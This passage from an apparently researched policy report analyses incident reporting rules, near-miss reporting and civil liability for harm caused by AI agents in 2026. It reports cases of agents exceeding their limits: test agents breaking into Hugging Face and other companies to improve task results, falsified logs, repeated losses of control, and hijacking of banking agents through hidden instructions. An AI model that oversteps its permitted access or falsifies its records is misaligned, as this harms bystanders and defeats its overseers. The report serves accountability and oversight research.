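Google argued that the breaches did no harm because the model stopped each time it identified a system as real. That is good news, if Google's description is right. Google also compared the episode to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find its weaknesses, but these three companies had not invited anyone to test their systems. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also argued its safety checks had worked as intended. However, the open internet connection means that at least one safeguard had failed. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks, regardless of what happened next.

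The table includes only accidents that someone has found, so the true delays are probably longer on average. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* observed in August that all the incidents known by then had taken at least several days to detect, and called for better monitoring and shutdown mechanisms.

### Laboratories and victims

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the US practices help laboratories manage their own agents but leave exposed the organisations those agents harm. Parnes, an executive at a company that sells security services, cites two such delays, the 72 days in Philadelphia and 84 days in telling Australia about another incident. The 72-day figure matches the dates the police gave, but it understates the victim's wait, which was 81 days.

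The agencies have a partial answer. A laboratory controls the agent, the logs and the off switch, so most of the useful advice has to be for laboratories. The practices also include notifying affected parties and giving victims a way to make contact. In May, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had already published guidance for organisations that adopt AI agents, including advice to limit agents' access to sensitive data and monitor them continuously.

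However, that guidance is for an agent's users, while RubyGems and the Philadelphia police were bystanders with no reason to expect an agent. Ordinary security helped some bystanders. A spam filter caught the false tip, the software registry's systems removed Anthropic's malicious package, and a suspicious maintainer stopped the code in the British test. But a bystander can't tell from a spam filter whose agent sent the message, or whether the same agent did anything else. To find out, it needs prompt notice from the operator and a right to see the relevant records, and the voluntary practices don't guarantee either.

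### What the law requires

NIST's May 2026 workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, use "incident reporting" to mean formal notice to a designated public body, as distinct from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Three laws require such notice specifically for AI, although two of them had yet to take effect, in whole or in part, in December 2026.

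| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed to December 2027 or August 2028) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption | National market surveillance authority | Set by member states |
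| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, defined by the same kinds of harm | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour notices | Up to $1 million per violation |
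| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Similar to California's | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The EU's high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, while separate rules for general-purpose models apply to developers such as OpenAI and Google. For developers that sign it, a voluntary code of practice replaces "without undue delay" with fixed reporting deadlines, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 for most other harm. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, the category closest to the incidents of 2026. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it could exclude something like the research model in the July intrusion.

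California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined. The law defines four types of critical safety incident. The first two are loss of control over a model and tampering with or theft of its internal parameters, which count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

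Most of the accidents described so far would probably not meet that standard. The breaches at Anthropic and Google and the false tip in Philadelphia injured nobody, and no damage came close to $1 billion. The falsified logs in the July intrusion could count as deception, but OpenAI would first have to judge that they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's legislature first passed a broader version of the RAISE Act. It could also have covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this was evidence of greater danger. Later amendments brought the trigger closer to California's.

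Another weakness of the deadlines is that they generally run from when a developer discovers an incident or learns enough to recognise it. A developer that took six months to notice a breach and reported it 14 days later would meet California's deadline, while one that noticed the next day and took 16 days to report would miss it. Shorter deadlines don't solve this, and could discourage companies from looking for incidents. A duty to report has to come with a duty to monitor, or with outsiders who check whether developers are monitoring.

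Ordinary cybersecurity law covers some of the gaps through reporting duties for victims. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes a 2022 US law that will require critical infrastructure companies to report significant cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. CISA had not finished the rules by September 2026. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would set a 72-hour reporting limit for large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. But victims can report only the incidents they notice, and the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

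### Outside audits

Illinois SB 315 would add outside audits to AI developers' duties. An auditor can search for accidents that the developer missed and ask why the company decided that an incident wasn't serious enough to report. How much an auditor finds depends on access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR will have transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, and employees will be permitted to share confidential information with it. This is wider access than OpenAI gave the investigators of the July intrusion, and it makes METR more likely to find any further incident.

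Anthropic has also proposed a role for outside evaluators in a draft federal law. According to a Politico report of 16 October, relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the US Commerce Department would periodically examine each leading developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

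The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could halt its development or use. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. California's definition of a catastrophic risk uses the same figures, so the bill is aimed at disasters rather than accidents like those of 2026.

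The bill would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Having the department assign evaluators to developers would be safer. The bill would also override certain state laws, including California's, although Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority if there is no strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

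### Near misses and the lesson of aviation

A law that requires reports only after deaths or a billion dollars of damage will produce few reports, and an industry can't learn much from a handful of disasters. Near misses are more common. If there are 100 near misses for every serious accident, an industry with two serious accidents a year could also learn from 200 near misses, as long as they are reported.

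American aviation built a system for reporting near misses after a disaster that an earlier warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

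The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. The FAA still pays for the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details before adding them to a public database. If a report describes a continuing danger, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

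People who report are protected in two ways. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports on to the authorities. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the fine or suspension for someone who filed a report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and must be the person's first established violation in five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

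The system has received around two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed who sent one. Flying became far safer over the same period, but better aircraft, training and warning systems contributed too, and nobody can isolate the effect of the reports. The reports also do not measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to send them. The system has clearly led large numbers of professionals to describe their own mistakes, and has passed on warnings that one airline might otherwise have kept to itself.

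AI has the beginnings of such a system. The US practices invite reports of near misses, and NIST, like NASA, does not regulate the companies that would send them. But the practices offer no immunity, and each company can describe an event in its own way. In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of misbehaviour by its models.

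Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, calls for a common incident record that countries could exchange even if their laws differ. The record would cover the agent's task and tools, what it did beyond that task, how it was detected and stopped, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions under which work resumed. Regulators and affected operators could receive confidential technical details, while the public got a summary. The article acknowledges that careful records cost money and could burden small research teams, and suggests common templates and shared testing facilities to reduce the cost.

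Copying the aviation system exactly wouldn't work, because pilots report their own errors, while an engineer who sees an agent do something it shouldn't may have to report an employer's error. The engineer needs protection from the company as well as from the government. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to give them an internal channel for reporting anonymously.

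### Protecting reports without excusing harm

A company is more likely to report an accident if the report can't be used against it. But if reporting cancelled all liability, victims would bear the cost and developers would have less reason to be careful. Suppose an agent causes 100 of harm, and the developer must pay for it if it reports. If it stays silent and investigators have a 10 per cent chance of tracing the accident, it expects to pay only 10. An extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed 900 before silence became the more expensive choice:

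0.1 × (100 + 900) = 100.

If better logs and tracing raise the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, an extra penalty of more than 100 is enough. A modest penalty, on top of the developer's compensation to the victim, can therefore work if accidents are hard to hide.

Near misses are much easier to deal with than accidents because no victim needs compensation. The government can promise not to fine a company that reports one without depriving anyone of a payment. Reporting still takes staff time and may embarrass the company, though confidentiality reduces the embarrassment. The aviation system works roughly this way, with immunity for near misses but not for accidents.

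After an accident, a law could bar the victim from using the company's report in court but still let the victim demand the logs and prove the same facts from those. Alternatively, the government could waive or reduce its fine if the company reports promptly, and leave the victim's claim untouched. Both give the company some reason to report. The second is simpler, because courts would not have to decide which facts the victim learned from the report and which it could have learned elsewhere.

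California protects reports in a more limited way. It exempts them from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without identifying details. This may ease a company's fear of bad publicity or exposing trade secrets, but it does not reduce penalties.

Security researchers already have a version of immunity. According to Help Net Security, CISA and four allied agencies advise software companies to promise good-faith researchers that looking for flaws is authorised under anti-hacking laws. This promise is easy to justify because the researchers did not create the flaws. An operator that reports its own agent may have caused the problem through carelessness, so its protection needs conditions.

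A company might report every near miss, receive immunity and change nothing. The aviation rule limits this by denying the waiver to anyone found to have committed another violation in the past five years. That would be too strict for a developer that runs millions of tasks, because it might have several unrelated near misses in a month. It would be better to withdraw protection if the same weakness caused another incident after the company had time to fix it. Protection should also lapse if the company knowingly ignored a danger, falsified its records or reported late.

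Without rules of this kind, voluntary disclosure is risky for companies. The National Law Review advises them to conduct incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, which can keep the investigation's records out of court. The US practices that call for these investigations also call for companies to share timelines and transcripts with the people their agents have harmed, who may be about to sue.

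## Civil liability of developers and operators

A victim who sues for compensation does not have to prove that anyone meant to cause harm. A company may have to pay because it was careless, and for a few dangerous activities it must pay however careful it was. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be more careful, so civil liability can influence decisions that a threat of retaliation does not affect, such as OpenAI's decision to let its test continue despite warning signs.

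### Negligence and strict liability compared

The best-known test for negligence comes from an American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge with nobody aboard had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on it. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

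B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually compare the cost of each extra precaution with the expected harm it prevents. In the earlier example of a developer's spending on care, spending 2 prevents 6 of expected harm, so a developer that spends nothing is negligent. Spending 5 instead of 2 costs another 3 but prevents only 1 more of expected harm, so the law does not require it.

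Both rules lead this developer to spend 2 on care, because spending nothing would cost it 10 under either. If an accident happens despite that care, the developer owes nothing under negligence but pays for the harm under strict liability.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that the two rules differ in how much risky activity they allow. Suppose a test run is worth 5 to the developer, proper care costs 2, and an expected harm of 4 to outsiders remains even with that care. Under negligence, a developer who takes proper care isn't liable for the remaining harm, so it gains 3 by running the test, even though the test produces a net loss of 1 once the harm to outsiders is counted. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay 6 in care and damages, so it wouldn't run the test.

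| Developer's choice | Its gain under negligence | Its gain under strict liability | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run it without care | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Run it with proper care | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Under negligence, the careful developer goes ahead because it gains 3. Outsiders bear the expected loss of 4, so society has a net loss of 1. Under strict liability, the developer bears the expected loss and cancels the run. A court applying negligence could reach the same result only by ruling that the run should never have taken place, and judges rarely examine how often a company should do something it does carefully.

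The comparison changes if the run's results also help other laboratories avoid accidents. If that help is worth 3 to them, society gains 2 from the run, but a strictly liable developer would still cancel it. Tests of dangerous abilities, like those at OpenAI and AISI, may well benefit outsiders in this way, though a government could pay for the tests directly instead of relaxing strict liability.

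Courts also need less information to apply strict liability. To apply Hand's formula, a judge or jury must know which precautions were available, what they cost and how well they would have worked. In a new field, developers know far more about this than anyone else. If OpenAI's engineers knew of a cheap monitor that nobody outside the company had heard of, a court would be unlikely to find the company negligent for not using it. Under strict liability, the company would install the monitor anyway to reduce the damages it has to pay.

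Victims can sometimes prevent accidents too, but Shavell found that strict liability gives them little reason to if they expect full compensation and courts don't reduce awards for carelessness. He concluded that no liability rule gives both injurers and victims the right incentives for both how much care they take and how much they engage in the activity.

### Four ways to sue over the July intrusion

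Hugging Face has not tested any of this in court. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that on 31 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action at that time, though he wanted some way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. If Hugging Face had sued in the United States, it could have tried four main legal routes.

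| Route | What the victim must prove | Does reasonable care protect the defendant? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and this caused a loss that the law compensates | Yes |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | Not in itself, though a reasonably safe design usually does |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The defendant's activity stays highly dangerous despite reasonable care, is not in common use, and caused the harm | No |
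| Employer's liability | An employee committed a civil wrong in the course of the job | No, if the employee was at fault |

Negligence is the most likely route to liability. Hugging Face could point to the warnings in May and June, and to OpenAI's choice to remove the filters without watching the agents more closely. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. That admission is damaging under Hand's formula, because setting up an alarm and responding to it would have been a small burden compared with the harm that hundreds of escaped agents could do over several days.

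OpenAI could argue that nobody foresaw this kind of accident. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told The Straits Times that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent, but that later defendants could not. Proving that someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he said. However, OpenAI's argument is weakened because its own staff had seen agents break their limits before July.

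The greater obstacle may be that American courts usually let victims of negligence recover for injuries and damaged property, but not for purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes in 2015, local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company, but the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they could not recover those losses through negligence. To recover what it spent investigating the intrusion, replacing credentials and securing its servers, Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that a compromised server counts as damaged property, and courts have disagreed about similar claims. OpenAI could also argue that weak security at Hugging Face contributed to the damage, which might reduce the award.

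Product liability is a poor fit for the July intrusion. The research model behind most of the participating agents was never for sale, and OpenAI had removed the safeguards that customers receive with GPT-5.6 Sol. Product liability would better suit a case such as a business buying an agent that then deletes a stranger's files. People harmed by a defective product can usually sue its maker even if they didn't buy it. If the defect is in the design, they generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

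Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, but they are moving toward treating it as one. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a system that keeps learning after release has no fixed design to examine, and that developers, data suppliers and the businesses using it may all have shaped the behaviour that caused the harm.

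The third route imposes strict liability for activities such as blasting or storing large amounts of explosives. DT Next's *Product liability*, a reprinted newspaper editorial, compares AI to a pet tiger. If the tiger bites a neighbour, the owner is liable however well he trained or guarded it. The editorial also cites the law professor Bryan Choi, who points out that American lawmakers once applied strict liability to aviation. Most states that made aircraft owners strictly liable for ground damage later dropped the rule as flying became safer and more common. Strict liability could likewise apply to AI agents only until developers know how to control them.

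Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training and releasing the most advanced systems is abnormally dangerous, because nobody yet knows how to make them reliably safe. In tort law, that classification makes developers liable without proof of negligence. Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, even if the developer showed no malice. The worst AI accidents could cost more than any company can pay, so ordinary damages would leave developers bearing too little of the risk. Weil would make up the shortfall by increasing the awards for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

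Suppose careless testing causes ten small accidents, each doing 1 unit of harm, for every catastrophe that does 10,000. If no developer could pay for the catastrophe, ordinary damages would total 10. Adding 1,000 in damages for each small accident would bring the total to 10,010, the full expected harm. The Hugging Face intrusion is the kind of case Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but exposed a larger danger.

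His proposal would be hard to carry out. A court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an award of 1,001 times the harm would give a developer a strong reason to hide its next small accident. Hugging Face would face a more basic problem with strict liability under existing law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the leading American summary of accident law, limits the rule to activities with a highly significant risk of physical harm, but the July agents took data and credentials. Running AI agents is also becoming common, which makes it harder to call abnormal.

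The fourth route would treat an AI agent as an employee. According to The Straits Times, Weil wrote in the newsletter Transformer that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but that the law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now". This is awkward because a company can reduce its liability by replacing a person with a machine that does the same thing.

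An employer's liability depends on the employee having committed a wrong, however, and an AI agent has no legal duties to break. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* therefore proposes giving agents duties of their own. Courts could more simply ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong, but the Institute warns that this comparison could lead them to overlook important differences between people and AI systems. For example, a human who copies someone's password usually knows what he is doing, while what an agent knows is debatable.

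Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find intent in anything that is not human. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's legal informatics centre, think courts could do so without treating AI as a person. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, they argue that courts already infer intent from behaviour and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They would have courts consider how far an agent went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its behaviour can be explained, whether its design encouraged people to trust it, and where it was working. If a court found intent, the companies behind the agent would be liable rather than the agent itself.

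If courts accepted this kind of approach, OpenAI's instructions might not protect it from liability. An employer can be liable for an employee who does the assigned job by forbidden means, though usually not for one who abandons the job for private reasons. OpenAI had instructed the July agents to use one specified weakness per task. They broke into Hugging Face to improve their results on those tasks, which looks more like doing the job by forbidden means than abandoning it.

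For now, Dickinson Wright notes, American agency law treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it. A company therefore cannot blame the program. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave a customer, but the tribunal made the airline honour that advice. However, someone who injures another person with a tool is not automatically liable, and the victim often still has to show carelessness, as in the first route.

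Tokson says that legal experts disagree about whether a company should be strictly liable when its agent "totally breaks out", or liable only if it was negligent. For test runs like those of 2026, the argument for strict liability is stronger. The developer chooses whether to run the test, how to contain it and what to record, while a bystander such as RubyGems does not know the test is taking place. The argument for holding an ordinary business strictly liable is weaker if it uses a finished product as directed, since it can do little about the model's behaviour.

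### Lawsuits without the victim

At least three lawsuits over OpenAI's agents were filed between September and November 2026, but none by an organisation whose systems the agents had entered. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first on 29 September in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

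LASST relies on a California law, in effect since January 2026, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The Indian Express points out that a defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame. A victim suing for negligence would therefore still have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and LASST still has to show that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems, as the computer crime law requires.

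LASST, a non-profit that suffered no break-in, must also show that it has standing to sue. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST claims that it spent staff time and money dealing with the incident, which would give it standing under California's Unfair Competition Law. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Private claimants cannot win damages under that law, so LASST could obtain an order changing how OpenAI runs its tests, but the suit would not compensate Hugging Face.

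Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that Uthmeier wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party. The suit also covers ChatGPT's advertising and its use by children, so only part of it concerns accidents.

California followed on 16 November with the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a wrong that harms the general public. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its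 agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators the details. OpenAI told KPBS that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that the company has worked constructively with the state.

If the state proves these allegations, they would help private claimants too, since 80 earlier losses of control would make the next one very hard to call unforeseeable. The fines alone may not matter much. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 violations would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. However, a court could count each misled customer as a separate violation and reach a far larger sum. An order to test models more safely would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines.

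### Proving what happened inside a model

American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In the earlier example, the chance of an accident is 4 per cent with proper care and 10 per cent if the developer spends nothing on care. Proper care would have prevented six out of ten of the careless developer's accidents, so a victim can show a 60 per cent chance that carelessness was the cause, and win. If a smaller lapse raises the chance from 4 per cent to 7, only three accidents in seven, or about 43 per cent, result from the lapse. No victim can then show that the lapse was more likely than not the cause, so the developer pays no damages for it.

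In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) studied imagined accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They concluded that even an expert with access to the documents, training data and logs could struggle to prove what had caused a victim's harm. Such systems learn statistical patterns instead of following rules that someone wrote, so an expert may find no faulty line of code.

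The difficulty of explaining a model's behavior is greatest in product liability, where the victim has to identify a defect. A negligence claim can often avoid it. Hugging Face would not need to explain why the model produced a particular command if it could show that ordinary monitoring would have stopped the agents on the first day. It would need OpenAI's records to show this, and American claimants can demand relevant records once a lawsuit is under way. But RubyGems could not have sued anyone in May, because it did not know whose agents had flooded it.

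Courts and legislatures can help victims by changing who has to prove what. Under a presumption, the court assumes that a fact is true unless the defendant disproves it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that legal scholars have proposed presumptions, a full reversal of the burden of proof, and strict liability for harm from AI. In the example of the smaller lapse, reversing the burden would make the developer pay unless it proved that the accident would probably have happened anyway. The developer would still pay nothing if it could prove the percentages, because each accident had a 57 per cent chance of happening without the lapse, but it would pay for all seven accidents if it could not. A reversed burden helps victims when the figures are unknown and gives the developer a reason to keep good logs.

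The European Union has adopted some of these ideas in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Once the victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets.

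If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. A manufacturer also stays responsible for defects caused after the sale by software updates under its control.

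The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, but not for property or data used purely for work. A manufacturer is also exempt if it never put the product on the market, which would cover OpenAI's research model. It can also avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit that defence. The Directive would therefore put a family whose household agent wiped its computer in a much better position than a company whose servers were entered by a laboratory's agents.

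The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap. It covered claims based on fault, which companies could also have brought. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies harmed by someone else's agent therefore have to rely on the law of each member state.

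### American proposals

The Trump administration has rejected most new regulation of AI but supports liability. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to hold AI companies liable for what they build (FedScoop, *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*). Eastland (2026) observes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that this approach leads to a conflict over who should pay.

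On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, announced the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft on harm caused by AI agents (Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties are the right group to protect, because bystanders like Hugging Face and RubyGems have no contract with the developer and no say in its precautions. How much the law would help them depends on whether it covers purely financial losses and gives victims access to the developer's records.

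A draft bill by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn would allow claims for negligence and strict liability over harm from AI systems, including financial harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (Stone, 2026). If a developer and the business using its system both contributed to the harm, each would be liable for the whole loss. The victim could then collect from whichever has money, without working out how much each contributed. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, addresses the difficulty of proof. Victims could ask a court to infer a defect from the circumstances if such harm ordinarily results from one, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*.

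### Contracts that move the loss to customers

Developers can try to pass liability on to the businesses that buy their systems. Dickinson Wright describes new terms from one of the largest AI providers, under which a business customer is "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Such a contract does not bind third parties, who can still sue the developer. But if it also requires the customer to reimburse the developer for damages, the customer will bear the loss in the end.

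In the earlier example, a developer that expects to pay 100 for each accident takes proper care. If its customers have to reimburse nine tenths of that, each accident costs it only 10, and it spends nothing on care. In theory, customers would notice the risk and pay less for a dangerous model, which would restore the developer's incentive to take care. A large bank might be able to judge that risk, but a small shop could not.

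There is still a reason to leave some of the loss with customers: they decide which accounts an agent can use and how closely someone supervises it, and the developer cannot control either. The best division makes each side pay for the failures it could have prevented. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, comes close to this. It would let a victim recover the whole loss from either the developer or the business using the system, and the two would then divide the loss according to how much each contributed to it. The bill would also void contracts that shift a leading developer's liability to other businesses. The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft limit such terms more narrowly.

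A similar dispute concerns AI agents that manage bank customers' money. FedScoop reports that agents have attempted unauthorised actions in bank accounts, and that some American banks hold customers responsible for giving the agents access. At a Senate hearing, Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who should pay if an agent transferred a customer's money without authorisation. She declined to take a position, citing "a lot of unanswered questions".

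Existing law gives no clear answer either. Federal rules cap a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer, at $50 if the consumer reports it promptly. The cap generally does not apply if the consumer gave another person the means to use the account and that person made the transfer. It is unclear whether this exception covers an AI agent, which is not a person but was given access by the consumer.

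The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, thinks that agents should not have access to accounts yet, mainly because a criminal could use hidden instructions to make an agent empty one. The bank might not be able to tell such a hijacking from an accident, since the transfer could look the same. By contrast, a draft bill by Senator Mark Warner would require online platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users, including personal finance services, to let customers delegate tasks to agents, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. If banks have to admit agents that they did not choose and cannot inspect, making the banks pay for every mistake would be hard to justify, because the developer or the company offering the agent could do more to prevent mistakes.

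### Does liability prevent accidents?

The argument for liability assumes that people take more care when they expect to pay. This assumption could be tested in the United States, where 16 states adopted some form of no-fault car insurance between 1971 and 1976. Under no-fault insurance, an injured driver's own insurer pays, and drivers can sue each other only over more serious injuries. If the fear of lawsuits makes people drive carefully, road deaths should have risen in those states.

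*Insurance, Liability, and Accidents* (1982), by the economist Elisabeth Landes, compared fatal car accidents across US states before and after some of them limited lawsuits over car accidents. Modest limits seemed to raise fatal accidents by 2 to 5 per cent, and the strictest limits by as much as 10 to 15 per cent. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated the analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found no increase.

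Later studies disagree in the same way. In 2001, David Loughran of RAND compared trends in states with and without no-fault insurance and reported no effect on fatal accidents. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, published the same year by Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, reported more deaths under no-fault. Their method allowed for the possibility that states had adopted no-fault insurance because they already had accident problems. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) followed all the states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault insurance increased deaths by very roughly 6 to 10 per cent.

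The effect is hard to isolate because states did not adopt no-fault insurance at random, and most adopted it within a few years of the 1973 oil crisis and the national speed limit that followed. Any effect is probably modest, which would not be surprising, since drivers also risk their own lives and their insurers pay most claims even in states that allow lawsuits.

Unlike drivers, an AI developer's staff face no physical danger when an agent breaks into another company's servers, so liability could make a larger difference to their decisions. A company can also calculate expected damages more deliberately than a driver can. Both points suggest that the car studies understate what liability could do for AI, but neither is evidence that it would work.

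A 1994 American law provides some evidence about the liability of manufacturers. It exempted makers of small planes from most lawsuits once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that accidents then became more than a tenth less common among planes past that age. They attributed this to owners and pilots taking more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. The manufacturers had already built those planes, so the study could not measure whether liability had made them design safer ones. The study supports Shavell's point about victims who can prevent accidents, so it applies more to a business that runs an AI agent than to a bystander who has never heard of the agent.

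DT Next's editorial claims that lawsuits forced the makers of cars, planes, tobacco and opioids to change how they did business. Lawsuits did cost some of these companies billions. But regulation, publicity and new technology also changed these industries, and the editorial offers no way to separate their effects from those of the lawsuits.

### Innovation and unforeseeable harm

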